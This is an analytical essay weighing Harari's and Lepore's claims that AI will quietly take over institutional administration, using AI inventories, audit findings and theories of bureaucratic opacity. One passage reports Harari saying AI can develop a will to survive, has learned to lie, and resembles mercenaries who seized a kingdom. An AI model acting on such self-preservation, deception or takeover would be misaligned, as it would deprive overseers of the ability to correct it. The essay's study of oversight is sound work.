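# Will AI take over the administration of governments, banks and universities unseen? How to judge the claim that automation makes institutions opaque

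## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Administrative takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) is a scenario in which software gradually takes over the paperwork of governments, banks and universities, until their overseers can no longer see how these institutions make decisions. Power shifts without a revolt because loans, benefits, university places and prison sentences depend on documents that software comes to handle. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has put this case to a wide audience since 2024, and the American historian Jill Lepore has argued a related one about what she calls the "Artificial State". The usual replies are that institutions change slowly, that outsiders could hardly see into them before computers either, and that courts and auditors already hold them to account.

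"AI" and "institutions" each cover many different things, but people in this dispute often overlook that. A tax office that uses a computer to apply a printed tariff raises different problems from a bank that scores borrowers with a statistical model, so a few terms need defining first.

### Terms

A bureaucracy is an organisation that governs people or money through written rules and files. Its officials mostly make decisions about people they have never met, based on what is in the file. Tax authorities, the lending departments of banks and university admissions offices are bureaucracies in this neutral sense.

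An overseer is a person or body with the right to examine and correct such an institution: a minister, a legislature, a court, an auditor, a bank supervisor, or the governing body of a university. An institution is opaque when an overseer cannot find out how or why it reached a decision. Scrutability, the opposite of opacity, is how easily overseers can understand decisions and tell who is responsible for them. A bank that does not tell an applicant why it rejected them, but answers every question from its supervisor, is not opaque in this sense, though the applicant has a grievance.

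The software differs too. Take an office that awards student grants.

- A **rule-based system** applies conditions that people wrote out, for instance that the office pays a grant if household income falls below a set figure and the applicant has a place on a course. An auditor can read the conditions and check a case by hand, although several thousand interacting conditions may defeat a patient reader.
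- A **learned model** takes its behaviour from past data. The office supplies, say, 10,000 old applications and a record of which ones turned out to be fraudulent. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores match that record as closely as possible, and the model then scores new applications. Nobody wrote down the condition that sends a particular student to the fraud team, and there may be no short statement of it.
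- A **language model** is a learned model that reads and writes text, such as the systems behind chatbots. In the grants office it might summarise an applicant's letter or draft a refusal.
- An **AI agent** is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. It could open the file, look up the family's income in a tax database, write the decision and send it.

### Harari's argument

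Harari (2024), in *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, an essay for the Financial Times, starts with land ownership. Before writing, owning a field meant that the neighbours agreed it belonged to the owner, and so did not build on it or take the harvest. This limited owners, because their neighbours might not accept their right to sell to a foreigner. It also limited kings, because without records no ruler could remember who owned which field in hundreds of villages, which made it hard to raise taxes and pay armies.

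Writing changed this in Mesopotamia about 5,000 years ago. Once a clay tablet proved ownership, its holder could win in court even if the whole village remembered otherwise, and could sell the field by handing the tablet over. Records in a distant archive could now determine who owned a field. Taxes, standing armies and large centralised states followed, and tax-collectors, paymasters, accountants, archivists and lawyers gained power that did not depend on physical strength.

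Harari next argues that a bureaucracy is an artificial environment in which mastery of one narrow field is enough to move money, people and soldiers. His example is a corporate lawyer, who alone in the savannah is no match for a lion. If a state imposes a bureaucratic system on the savannah, however, the lawyer becomes more powerful than all the lions, whose survival now depends on people who draft and move documents.

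AI suits that environment. In 2024 he described AI systems as "idiot savants", good at chess, protein folding or composing text but unable to raise a robot army. That limitation matters little inside an institution, because the work there is narrow. He expected millions of "AI bureaucrats" to decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job, who goes to jail and whose home an air force bombs. He therefore closes the essay by asking, "Why rebel against a system, if you can take it over from within?"

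He also argues that people would overlook it because evolution prepared the human mind to fear predators, while bureaucracy is too recent for us to have evolved a similar instinct against "death by document". He considers Kafka's *The Trial*, a novel about a man whom a court prosecutes without telling him the charge, a better guide to the danger than *The Terminator*.

Harari grants that AI bureaucrats may make institutions much more efficient and even fairer, and may bring better healthcare, education, justice and security. His claim is about who holds power and who can correct a mistake, so a study in which a model judges borrowers more accurately than loan officers do would not refute it. A scandal over a faulty model would not establish it either, because human clerks also make mistakes.

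The only developed example in the essay is social media. Companies gave their algorithms the goal of raising user engagement. Trial on millions of users showed that greed, hate and fear hold attention, and the algorithms spread material to match. In doing so they took over the job of news editor, which Marat, Lenin and Mussolini had all held and used. Harari regards this as a major reason for the spread of conspiracy theories and for social unrest, but he offers no data for the causal link. Even if he is right, the example transfers poorly to administration. No one signs the millions of choices a news feed makes, whereas a benefits office sends its decisions to named people, usually under a statute and often with a right of appeal, so a court or an auditor can review them. We can learn little from the history of Facebook about whether they do so in practice.

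### How the argument changed between 2024 and 2026

*AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview Harari gave to the magazine Noema before the American election of 2024, describes the same mechanism, in which people insert AIs into existing systems, so the AIs don't need to build anything from scratch. Harari also distinguishes a tool, whose user decides what to do with it, from an agent, which decides for itself. He argues that democracies survive their own errors because elections, courts, a free press and other self-correcting mechanisms can find a bad decision at the centre and reverse it. In a dictatorship, he says, a central AI would sooner or later make a terrible mistake that nobody could put right. The argument applies just as well to a ministry in a democracy, and it shifts attention from how clever the software is to whether the overseers can still correct its errors.

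By January 2026 the argument had a different basis. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos in which Harari said that AI already puts words in order better than many people can, and that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including the legal system. He then discussed legal persons, which have rights and duties of their own under the law. Companies have this status in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but human directors or trustees make the decisions for them. An AI with legal personality could run a bank account, bring a lawsuit or manage a company without a human making the decisions. Harari also made the claim about opacity explicit, comparing people to horses, which can see a few coins change hands when they are sold but have no idea what money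 is. In ten years, he suggested, people may understand finance no better than horses understand money.

Harari's 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford, addresses the objection that AI succeeds only in closed settings such as chess and will never matter outside them. According to Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, a machine-made summary of the lecture, he answered that every intelligence depends on an environment with a long history behind it. In his comparison, ancient microbes made room for later forms of life by filling the air with oxygen, and humans have now filled the world with data, which favours AI. The video's description calls AIs "native bureaucrats" that can remember all laws and transactions far better than a person. Perfect recall of the law would help an official, but much of administrative work consists of finding out things the law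 doesn't contain, such as whether an applicant's landlord filled in the form truthfully.

The later versions also make larger claims about AI itself. The 2024 version assumed only a model with a narrow goal and a place in the system. At Davos, according to the Digital Watch transcript, Harari said that AI can acquire a will to survive and has learned to lie. He compared it with the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in the half-legendary story, came to fight for a British king and then took his country. Those mercenaries rebelled, so the comparison fits poorly with an argument meant to show that no rebellion is necessary. The administrative claim does not depend on the comparison, since an auditor of the grants office does not have to settle whether the software wants anything.

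Harari also switches between the present and future tense. In the Financial Times essay, AI bankers "will decide" on loans. In the Noema interview, banks already have AIs "deciding whether to give us a loan". At Davos he spoke of ten years from now and conceded that, for now, humans still think better. He gives no count of decisions for any institution in any of the three. His claim is therefore part description and part forecast, and a survey of today's tax offices can refute only the description.

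Harari's vocabulary raises another difficulty. He told Noema that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, "then it is not AI", and that an AI "learns and changes by itself". That definition excludes rule-based systems from his argument, even a badly built one that no official understands. His use of "agent", however, is much broader than the computing term "AI agent" and includes systems that rank news feeds or score loans. Contrary to his description, many learned models stay fixed between updates, so an auditor with access to the model can run the same case through it twice and compare the results.

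### Lepore's Artificial State

Lepore, who teaches history and law at Harvard, raises a similar alarm, drawing on the history of politics. *The Artificial State* (Lepore, 2024), a New Yorker essay published within weeks of Harari's, linked the growing role of algorithms in American civic life to a collapse of trust in government. Lepore developed the idea in two lectures at Yale in February 2026, "Government by Machine" and "What Robots Want", and a book followed in August.

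The lecture announcement *Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Yale University* (Tanner Lectures, 2026) defines the Artificial State as a digital communications infrastructure that governments and private corporations use to organise and automate political and other public discourse. It includes direct mail and robocalls as well as predictive algorithms, bots and AI. *Rule by automation*, Szalai's (2026) review of the book for the New York Times, quotes the book's broader definition, "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations".

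The two historians are largely looking at different things. Harari writes about bureaucrats that decide cases, while Lepore writes mostly about how campaigns, platforms and governments reach citizens. Even strong evidence against micro-targeted advertising doesn't show who decides a disability claim. Their accounts overlap on how the trouble began. Szalai reports that Lepore traces the Artificial State to a "perfectly sensible" wish to make government run more smoothly, and follows it from counting people in a census to registering them under identification numbers and then to AI.

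Her account of power comes closest to the problem of opacity. She pairs monarchies and theocracies with mystery, republics with facts, and the Artificial State with data and prediction. Machines are supposed to know what humans cannot, and this "mystification" keeps their owners in power. In *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, an interview from Harvard FAS, she says that the Artificial State only appears to run by machine, while a handful of billionaires, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, steer it. The difference from Harari matters in practice because a legislature can order owners to disclose workings they keep secret, but disclosure would not explain workings that are beyond human understanding, as in the comparison with horses.

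Lepore also differs from Harari on the outcome. The Yale announcement describes the eventual fall of the Artificial State as almost inevitable. In an interview with Harvard FAS, she said of its dominance, "This isn't inevitable", and pointed to a growing public backlash. In the book, she also warns against trusting historians' predictions, which would include Harari's.

Szalai finds Lepore's treatment of the past sentimental. Lepore writes about the voice vote and the raised hand, while the citizen with a badly paid job is rushing to the polls before they close. The same objection applies to administration. Anyone who compares an automated office with the one it replaced needs an accurate picture of the older office, including its queues and lost files.

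### Four propositions

For one institution or for all of them, the claim comes apart into four propositions:

1. AI makes or shapes a large share of the decisions.
2. The humans who sign the decisions no longer decide.
3. Overseers cannot reconstruct the reasons.
4. Nobody notices in time, and nobody can reverse the change.

The full claim holds only if all four propositions are true of the same institution. An office that automates every decision but publishes a complete account of how it does so would not be opaque, though it would worry some people for other reasons. An office can also hide its reasons without using computers. Someone who gives each proposition a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full claim a probability of about 0.41 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader can therefore find every step of Harari's argument likely and still think the conclusion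 more likely false than true.

**The share of decisions.** A reliable inventory would count against this proposition if it showed that people or rule-based systems settle most cases and that learned models do little more than translate letters. Counting systems can mislead in either direction, because one fraud model may affect every claimant in a country while fifty chatbots on government websites affect nobody's entitlement. "Shapes" also needs a limit. A model that sorts applications into a fast queue and a slow one refuses nobody, but it can still influence decisions because officials open files from the slow queue expecting to find something wrong. A workable test is how often the outcome would have been different without the model. If it hardly ever would have been, the model does not shape decisions in a way that should concern an overseer.

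Many institutions keep human review, meaning that an official must approve, or may overrule, what a system proposes. The official's presence shows little about how closely anyone checks the proposal, as an example from Harari illustrates. When Noema asked him about the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, he reported two conflicting accounts, both of which have humans doing the shooting. In one, they bomb what the AI selects with very little oversight, because they lack the time or perhaps the will to go through the information. In the other, the AI draws attention to a building that nobody had thought of checking, and analysts review all the relevant data before anyone fires. Harari said that he did not know which account to believe and that practice had probably varied between phases of the war.

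That answer is careful, but it fits poorly with his statement later in the same interview that in war "the orders will come from the AI bureaucrats". Applied to a civilian office, it suggests that the proposition would be weakened if officials had the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the system, and overruled it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. A low rate of overruling would not settle the question, since officials rarely need to overrule a system that is rarely wrong. And if practice varied from month to month in one army, a finding about one department in one year will not hold for a whole government.

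**The reasons.** A court or auditor can test whether an institution can account for its decisions by taking a sample of past ones, asking for the reasons, and checking against the records that those reasons produced the outcomes. If this check routinely succeeds, the proposition fails, however complicated the software. A convincing explanation written afterwards is not enough, because a language model can write one for any decision, including a wrong one.

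The claim is also comparative, because it holds only if automation *makes* institutions more opaque than they were. It fails if overseers could see no more when clerks did the work, and human officials can also give reasons that were not their real ones. Harari's choice of *The Trial* is awkward here because Kafka imagined the perfectly opaque institution before electronic computers existed. The comparison with horses, which lack the concept of money, suits exotic financial instruments much better than ordinary casework. People who ask why a university rejected a candidate have all the concepts they need, but they may lack access to the file or a way of reading the model.

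**Notice and reversal.** These are separate claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Cases in which complaints, lawsuits, journalists or auditors exposed an automated system soon after it began work would count against the first. Harari's remark about tigers and documents is a conjecture about psychology, for which he cites no experiment. His own leading example counts against the first claim to some extent, because people have argued loudly in public about the influence of social media algorithms for years, though he would answer that the argument began too late. The first claim is also hard to test because the only failures available for study are those that somebody noticed.

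Evidence against the second would be institutions that withdrew a system and either went back to earlier methods or replaced it with one that overseers could examine, at a cost they could bear. An overseer usually has to decide whether one ministry can do without one system. That depends on particulars such as whether the ministry has kept the staff who know how to do the work and whether they can still use the old files. An overseer seldom has to switch off AI everywhere at once, and Harari may well be right to doubt that societies could do that.

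## Finding out what an institution has automated

The first proposition is about the share of decisions that AI makes or shapes. To estimate that share, overseers have to know which systems the institution runs. They can look in public registers, contracts, freedom-of-information releases, staff surveys and software logs. Each source has different gaps, so a system missing from one may appear in another.

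### The American inventory

An executive order has required American federal agencies to list their uses of AI since December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, combines their lists. Its inventory for 2025, last updated in mid-April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 "high-impact". Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports both figures, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites them from OMB's inventory.

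OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use" as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies must list uses at four stages: before deployment, in a pilot, in operation, and for one year after retirement. The total therefore includes many uses that are not yet in operation. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that 1,818 uses, about half of the total, were deployed or piloted.

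The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic or applied research, although they must include a research system that already significantly influences decisions about individuals. They may also withhold a use from the public if freedom-of-information law would protect it, but OMB does not let them do so just to avoid embarrassment. According to Brookings, the inventory also does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025.

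For paperwork, the most important gap is that agencies may report twenty common uses collectively, including sorting incoming email, summarising long reports and writing first drafts of documents. An agency can declare such a use once, however many of its offices rely on it, unless the use is high-impact. These tasks would make up much of the work of Harari's "AI bureaucrats".

The high-impact label is the closest the inventory comes to counting systems that affect individuals. The label applies when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it brings extra legal duties, such as testing. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact systems. Government Executive's examples of these include a tool that summarises clinical data, a telephone voicebot and a program that looks for unusual behaviour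 on a computer network, so the label covers more than decisions about people.

It also leaves out systems that may influence such decisions. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but agencies decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies had argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's question fits the word "shapes" in the first proposition far better than OMB's test does. A fraud score that an official reads before refusing a claim is part of the process, even if the official would call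 it one factor among several.

The growth figures deserve little weight. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 2024 and Brookings a 69% rise, because they start from different totals for that year (1,757 and roughly 2,130). NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started including research projects, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. The rest of the government added about 1,000 entries, but nobody can tell from the totals how many were new systems and how many were old ones listed for the first time.

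### What auditors found missing

The best evidence on the gaps comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO checked the AI inventory of one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. The IRS keeps an internal list and publishes part of it. In December 2024 the internal list had 107 uses and the public one 49. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126, and the IRS had marked 65 of these as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report. The public could see fewer than half, but GAO, as an overseer, had access to all 126.

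Uses missing from the internal list are more serious, because the agency's own AI team doesn't know about them either. GAO found several. The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and IRS officials told the auditors they had not known the service used AI. The criminal investigation unit had contracted for several AI tools that gather online information to build cases but had listed none of them. Its officials knew about the agency's AI rules but had not realised that the rules covered contractors' tools.

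Even a listed use may be hard to recognise. The IRS built a model to help choose which tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units later adopted it to select taxpayers for risk-based audits, and all three applications shared a single inventory entry. IRS officials considered this acceptable because the goal was similar. GAO objected that each application affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. Uses could also be listed late. The IRS began work on a system to identify possible insider threats in November 2022, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews of the inventory early that year because the AI team had lost staff.

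Contracts should fill some of these gaps, since outside firms built or helped build 72% of the deployed federal AI uses whose developers Brookings could identify. Procurement officials at the IRS told GAO that searching contracts for "AI" has limits, because a contract describes the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. They had not reviewed existing contracts, although an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. Searching contracts also misses software an agency builds itself, free tools, and AI features a supplier adds to a product the agency already owns.

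Outsiders can request documents under freedom-of-information law, if they know what to ask for. The ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, hosts a file titled "DOGE AI", whose pages are stamped with the number of such a request. One page comes from a memorandum on the duties of agencies' AI officers, which include maintaining the inventory. A reader can learn from that page who is responsible for the inventory, but not how any system treats a case. To find that out, an outsider would have to name a system in the request and ask for its test results or instructions.

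Some agencies had no public list to check. In a second report titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, the GAO found that the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and contracts, had released its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not explain why it had not released one earlier, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. Yet FedScoop reports that the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programmes as early as 2021 and had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. The agency had discontinued the fraud tool by the time it released the public inventory.

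### The British and Dutch registers

The British register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a collection of records in which public bodies explain how and why they use particular tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a written answer to Parliament from the science ministry, DSIT's *Government Departments* (2026). The standard dates from the beginning of 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would make publication compulsory for central departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which bodies and tools the requirement covers. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part.

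Making publication compulsory seems to have led the UK government to publish more records of its algorithmic tools. The Data in Government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, so more than two years of largely voluntary publication had produced six. The total has since reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's website. It also reports that the government kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified as of March that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or any tool that a department had failed to identify.

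The Dutch register, which opened in early 2022, is longer. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament in September that the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 on 1 January. Local authorities also contribute. No statute specifically requires publication, and the responsible minister saw no case for one yet, but pressure from parliament has partly made up for this. Members had tabled several motions about slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

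Other algorithms with a substantial effect on people may take longer to register. One ministry told the Dutch House of Representatives (2025) that it planned to register all of its own by the end of 2026. The ministries for justice and asylum told the House that they had identified 32 algorithms and AI systems for publication. In exceptional cases, such as when publication could harm a criminal investigation, organisations keep an internal record and release only what they safely can. Institutions compile the register's 1,000 entries themselves, so its completeness should be checked, and the interior ministry has asked the central government's audit service to do this.

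An overseer cannot rank the three countries by their totals. The American inventory counts planned and retired uses of AI, while the British and Dutch registers count algorithms or algorithmic tools, which can include rule-based systems.

An overseer also cannot tell from an entry whether the institution runs the system properly. The Netherlands Court of Audit inspected a police system called iTrechter, which works with profiles. Its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of answers to parliament, reports that the police had carried out no data protection impact assessment. For about half of the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data. Every profile had a clear purpose, but the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. Auditors need access to the system and its files to make findings like these.

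### Officials and chatbots

Registers are weakest on the language models that officials use for everyday reading and writing. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Those reports measure only access, and an employee with access may never open the chatbot or may use it all day to summarise case files.

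Surveys come closer to measuring actual use. By the end of 2024, 20% of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI and another 40% were considering it, according to an essay by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders. These figures are nearly two years old. They also cover only people who work for legislators, whose role is oversight, so they don't show how many of the officials who handle benefit claims or tax returns use AI.

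Neither figure measures use without approval. An official who pastes a claimant's letter into a private chatbot account on a phone creates no contract and leaves no trace in the office's logs. Anonymous surveys are probably the best way to find this, but people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. The question "Do you use AI at work?" is also too vague to help much. A better survey would ask whether someone had used a language model in the past week to summarise, assess or draft a decision in a real case, and whether the employer had approved that tool.

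For approved tools, logs can be more reliable than people's memory. If the office keeps them, they can record which file a tool opened, when, and what text it produced. An auditor can compare that text with the letter that went out and see how much the official changed. If the text is unchanged, the auditor can't tell from this comparison whether the official checked the whole file and agreed or read only the first line.

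### Whether AI entered government unseen

In their December 2025 essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders argue that AI is changing government step by step, "largely without our notice or consent". One of their examples is Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Private insurers that run Medicare plans for about thirty million people make wide use of algorithms to review, approve and deny treatment. Another example is the courts, where any judge can consult a chatbot while drafting an opinion and may have no duty to disclose it. Schneier and Sanders do not object to all such uses, but they are concerned about whether AI concentrates power or spreads it. They conclude that AI is already used in governing people, though it is not about to take over government entirely.

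An obvious objection to the claim that automation makes institutions opaque is that governments have published thousands of entries about their systems. In December 2024, the UK government presented a set of new records as a way to show how its tools work. According to the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs, the Dutch agency that pays state pensions published five more algorithms than it had to, for the sake of transparency. The Dutch Data Protection Authority finds that the organisations most open about their algorithms are often public bodies.

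In February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used these lists to report that 29 federal agencies had 2,987 active uses of AI, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs was developing a program to predict which veterans might attempt suicide. "Without notice" is therefore too strong as a general description of automation in the executive branch, though it is accurate for particular systems, such as the IRS criminal investigation tools.

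The reply works less well for the essay's own examples. The American inventory covers what agencies use, so it would not obviously include an insurer's software for judging treatment requests or a judge's private chatbot. Publishing an inventory is also little evidence that people consented to the systems in it. The American legislature voted for a list of AI systems, which is different from voting for the systems themselves, and claimants usually can't choose whether one of them processes their file.

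### From a list of systems to a share of decisions

Even a complete register would not show what share of decisions AI shapes, because OMB's form has no field for how many cases a system handles or how often it changes the result. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has about 33 entries in the 2025 inventory, compared with NASA's 425.

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year, refuses 10,000 of them, and has automated five steps. For each step, the last column gives the number of refused claims that the office would have paid without that step. No claim is counted twice.

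| Automated step | Cases handled | Refusals due to the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims into a fast and a slow queue | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Reading payslips and other documents | 80,000 | 800 |
| Scoring fraud risk | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Drafting letters | 100,000 | 0 |
| Summarising appeals | 4,000 | 200 |

The register lists only the fraud score. The office treats the sorting program as a workflow setting, a contractor supplies the document reader, and the two writing tools come under a general declaration about office software. The register therefore covers one of the five systems, but half of the 4,000 refusals that software causes. If the office instead withheld the fraud score as sensitive and listed the letter-drafting tool, the register would still cover one system, but none of those refusals.

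The choice of denominator matters just as much. Software handles every claim and changes the result in 4% of them, yet it accounts for 40% of refusals. A minister and a critic could each truthfully cite one of these figures. An overseer should ask for all three, and pay most attention to the share of refusals if the worry is that people wrongly lose money.

A real office would not have the figures in the last column, but an overseer could estimate them by taking 1,000 past claims at random, removing everything the software added, and having experienced officials decide them again. Suppose they reach a different result in 70 cases. Officials also disagree with one another, so a second group should decide the same claims from the same files. If the two groups differ in 30 cases, the software probably accounts for about 40 of the 70, or 4% of claims. This is a rough estimate, and it depends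 on the office having kept the original documents. If it has kept only the software's summaries, the officials would not see any information the software left out.

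## Telling the kinds of opacity apart

An auditor may know which systems a benefits office runs, and even how many refusals they cause, without knowing why the office refused a particular claim. According to the third proposition, the auditor has no way to find out. Whether that is true depends on the obstacle. The office may be withholding its reasons, the auditor may lack the training to follow them, or the software may have reached its result in a way that nobody can explain briefly. The first two obstacles existed in institutions long before computers.

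### Secrecy and expertise before computers

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, thought that officials owed much of their power to knowing more than the people who were supposed to control them. He called this "domination through knowledge" (quoted in Healy 2006, *Official Secrets*). In his view, technical training alone gave officials extraordinary power, and they gained more from what they learned on the job and from the files.

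Officials also had an interest in keeping that knowledge to themselves. In a passage that Harper's (2009) translates in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare*, Weber says that bureaucracy invented the official secret. He argues that officials conceal far more than their work requires because concealment protects them from criticism. They welcome a badly informed parliament because it is powerless, so they resist when its members try to obtain expert knowledge through inquiries.

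Weber's *Bureaucracy* compares the fully developed office to a machine for its precision and speed, and holds that "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind everything it does. An official either applies a rule to the case or weighs ends against means. Outsiders may never hear the reasons, but a court that obtains the file can argue about them. Anyone who claims that automation makes institutions more opaque has to show that it increases secrecy, widens the gap in expertise, or removes the debatable reasons.

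### Three obstacles and their remedies

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016), a widely used classification of opacity in software, includes the same two obstacles and adds a third, deliberate secrecy. A company or public body may keep a system secret to protect a trade secret, stop people from gaming it or avoid scrutiny. The remedy is a legal power to demand disclosure. If publication would help fraudsters, the institution can disclose the system to an auditor in confidence, as the IRS did when it showed the GAO its internal list of AI uses.

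Disclosing a system's code achieves little if nobody in the audit office can read it. This lack of technical knowledge is Burrell's second kind of opacity, and an overseer can reduce it by training staff, hiring specialists or paying independent experts.

The third kind comes from the complexity of learned models. Burrell's examples include programs that recognise handwritten digits and filter spam. Their programmers can inspect every number in them, but the numbers don't correspond to the steps a person would take to recognise a seven or a fraudulent email. An institution can choose a simpler model whose conditions people can read, though it may be less accurate. Otherwise the overseer has to test what the model does across many cases, as a regulator tests a medicine whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

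A remedy can look like transparency and still address the wrong kind of opacity. If a ministry publishes the several million numbers inside a fraud model, the model is no longer secret, but the legislature still can't tell why a claimant came under suspicion. A supplier may also claim that its product is too complex to explain when it is really a short list of weights that an auditor could understand in an afternoon.

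Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI is not necessarily opaque, and that gaps in responsibility result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. Digital systems don't automatically keep the records that accountability requires, so somebody has to specify them. A government that believes AI is unaccountable by nature may not ask for those records, and so may buy a system that is unaccountable because it doesn't keep them.

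Their argument is convincing about records and about who answers for a decision. It is less convincing about complexity, because a complete record of a model's inputs and outputs still contains no short reason for the result. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors accept that the mathematics of language models is not mysterious, but add that researchers often cannot tell what the patterns inside a model represent, and that some may match no human concept.

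### From the official to the programmer

Weber mentions a caricature that jurists of his time angrily rejected, in which a judge works like a vending machine. Documents and fees go in at the top, and the verdict comes out at the bottom with its reasons. By the 1990s, two Dutch agencies worked in much the same way. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they came to work like this.

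One of them awarded student grants. At first, its officials knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of parents who ran small shops and kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

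The agency began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that the computer could decide alone. Staff typed in the forms, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

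Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Discretion moves from the official at the counter to an official at a screen, who has much less of it, and finally to the designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn a statute into code. They decide how to define the statute's vague terms. The designers of the student finance system, for example, wrote one interpretation of the travel-expense rules into it, and the administrative court rejected it.

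This helps an overseer, because a court could examine the travel-expense rule, which applied to everyone, whereas a decision based on a glimpse of a car applied to one student and might never appear in a file. But the new arrangement was also more rigid. The other Dutch agency collected traffic fines. Under the old law, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded the offence and a computer sent out a fixed fine, with no such reduction.

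Politicians had approved the money and the legal changes, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they never explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament review how agencies translate statutes into software, that agencies publish their decision trees online, and that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the program ignores. These remedies address secrecy and rigidity, and they suit software that people can read.

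The account is about large offices that apply if-then laws to thousands of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it also fits teaching, nursing or policing. In a later chapter, Zouridis and Bovens (2020) also discuss organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions. The designers of a learned model choose the past data, the definition of fraud and the score that triggers an investigation, rather than writing every condition themselves. A court can question them about those choices, but they may be unable to explain a condition that the model learned from the data.

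American law has one procedure for making rules and another for applying them, which makes the position of programmers especially awkward. An agency must usually publish a proposal and invite comments when it makes a binding rule, and must generally notify the person affected and offer a hearing when it applies a rule to one person. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems make and apply rules at once and follow neither procedure. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, often without meaning to. The altered rule then governs every case, although nobody with the authority to make rules has adopted it.

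Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Colorado had introduced the system statewide after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

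Citron could identify the wrong rules because the system was rule-based and the state's release notes recorded the corrections. A patient lawyer could check those notes against the statute, which counts against the third proposition for this kind of software. Individual decisions were harder to reconstruct because the system did not record the facts and rules behind each step. Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but warns that less dramatic distortions elsewhere would be more likely to stay hidden.

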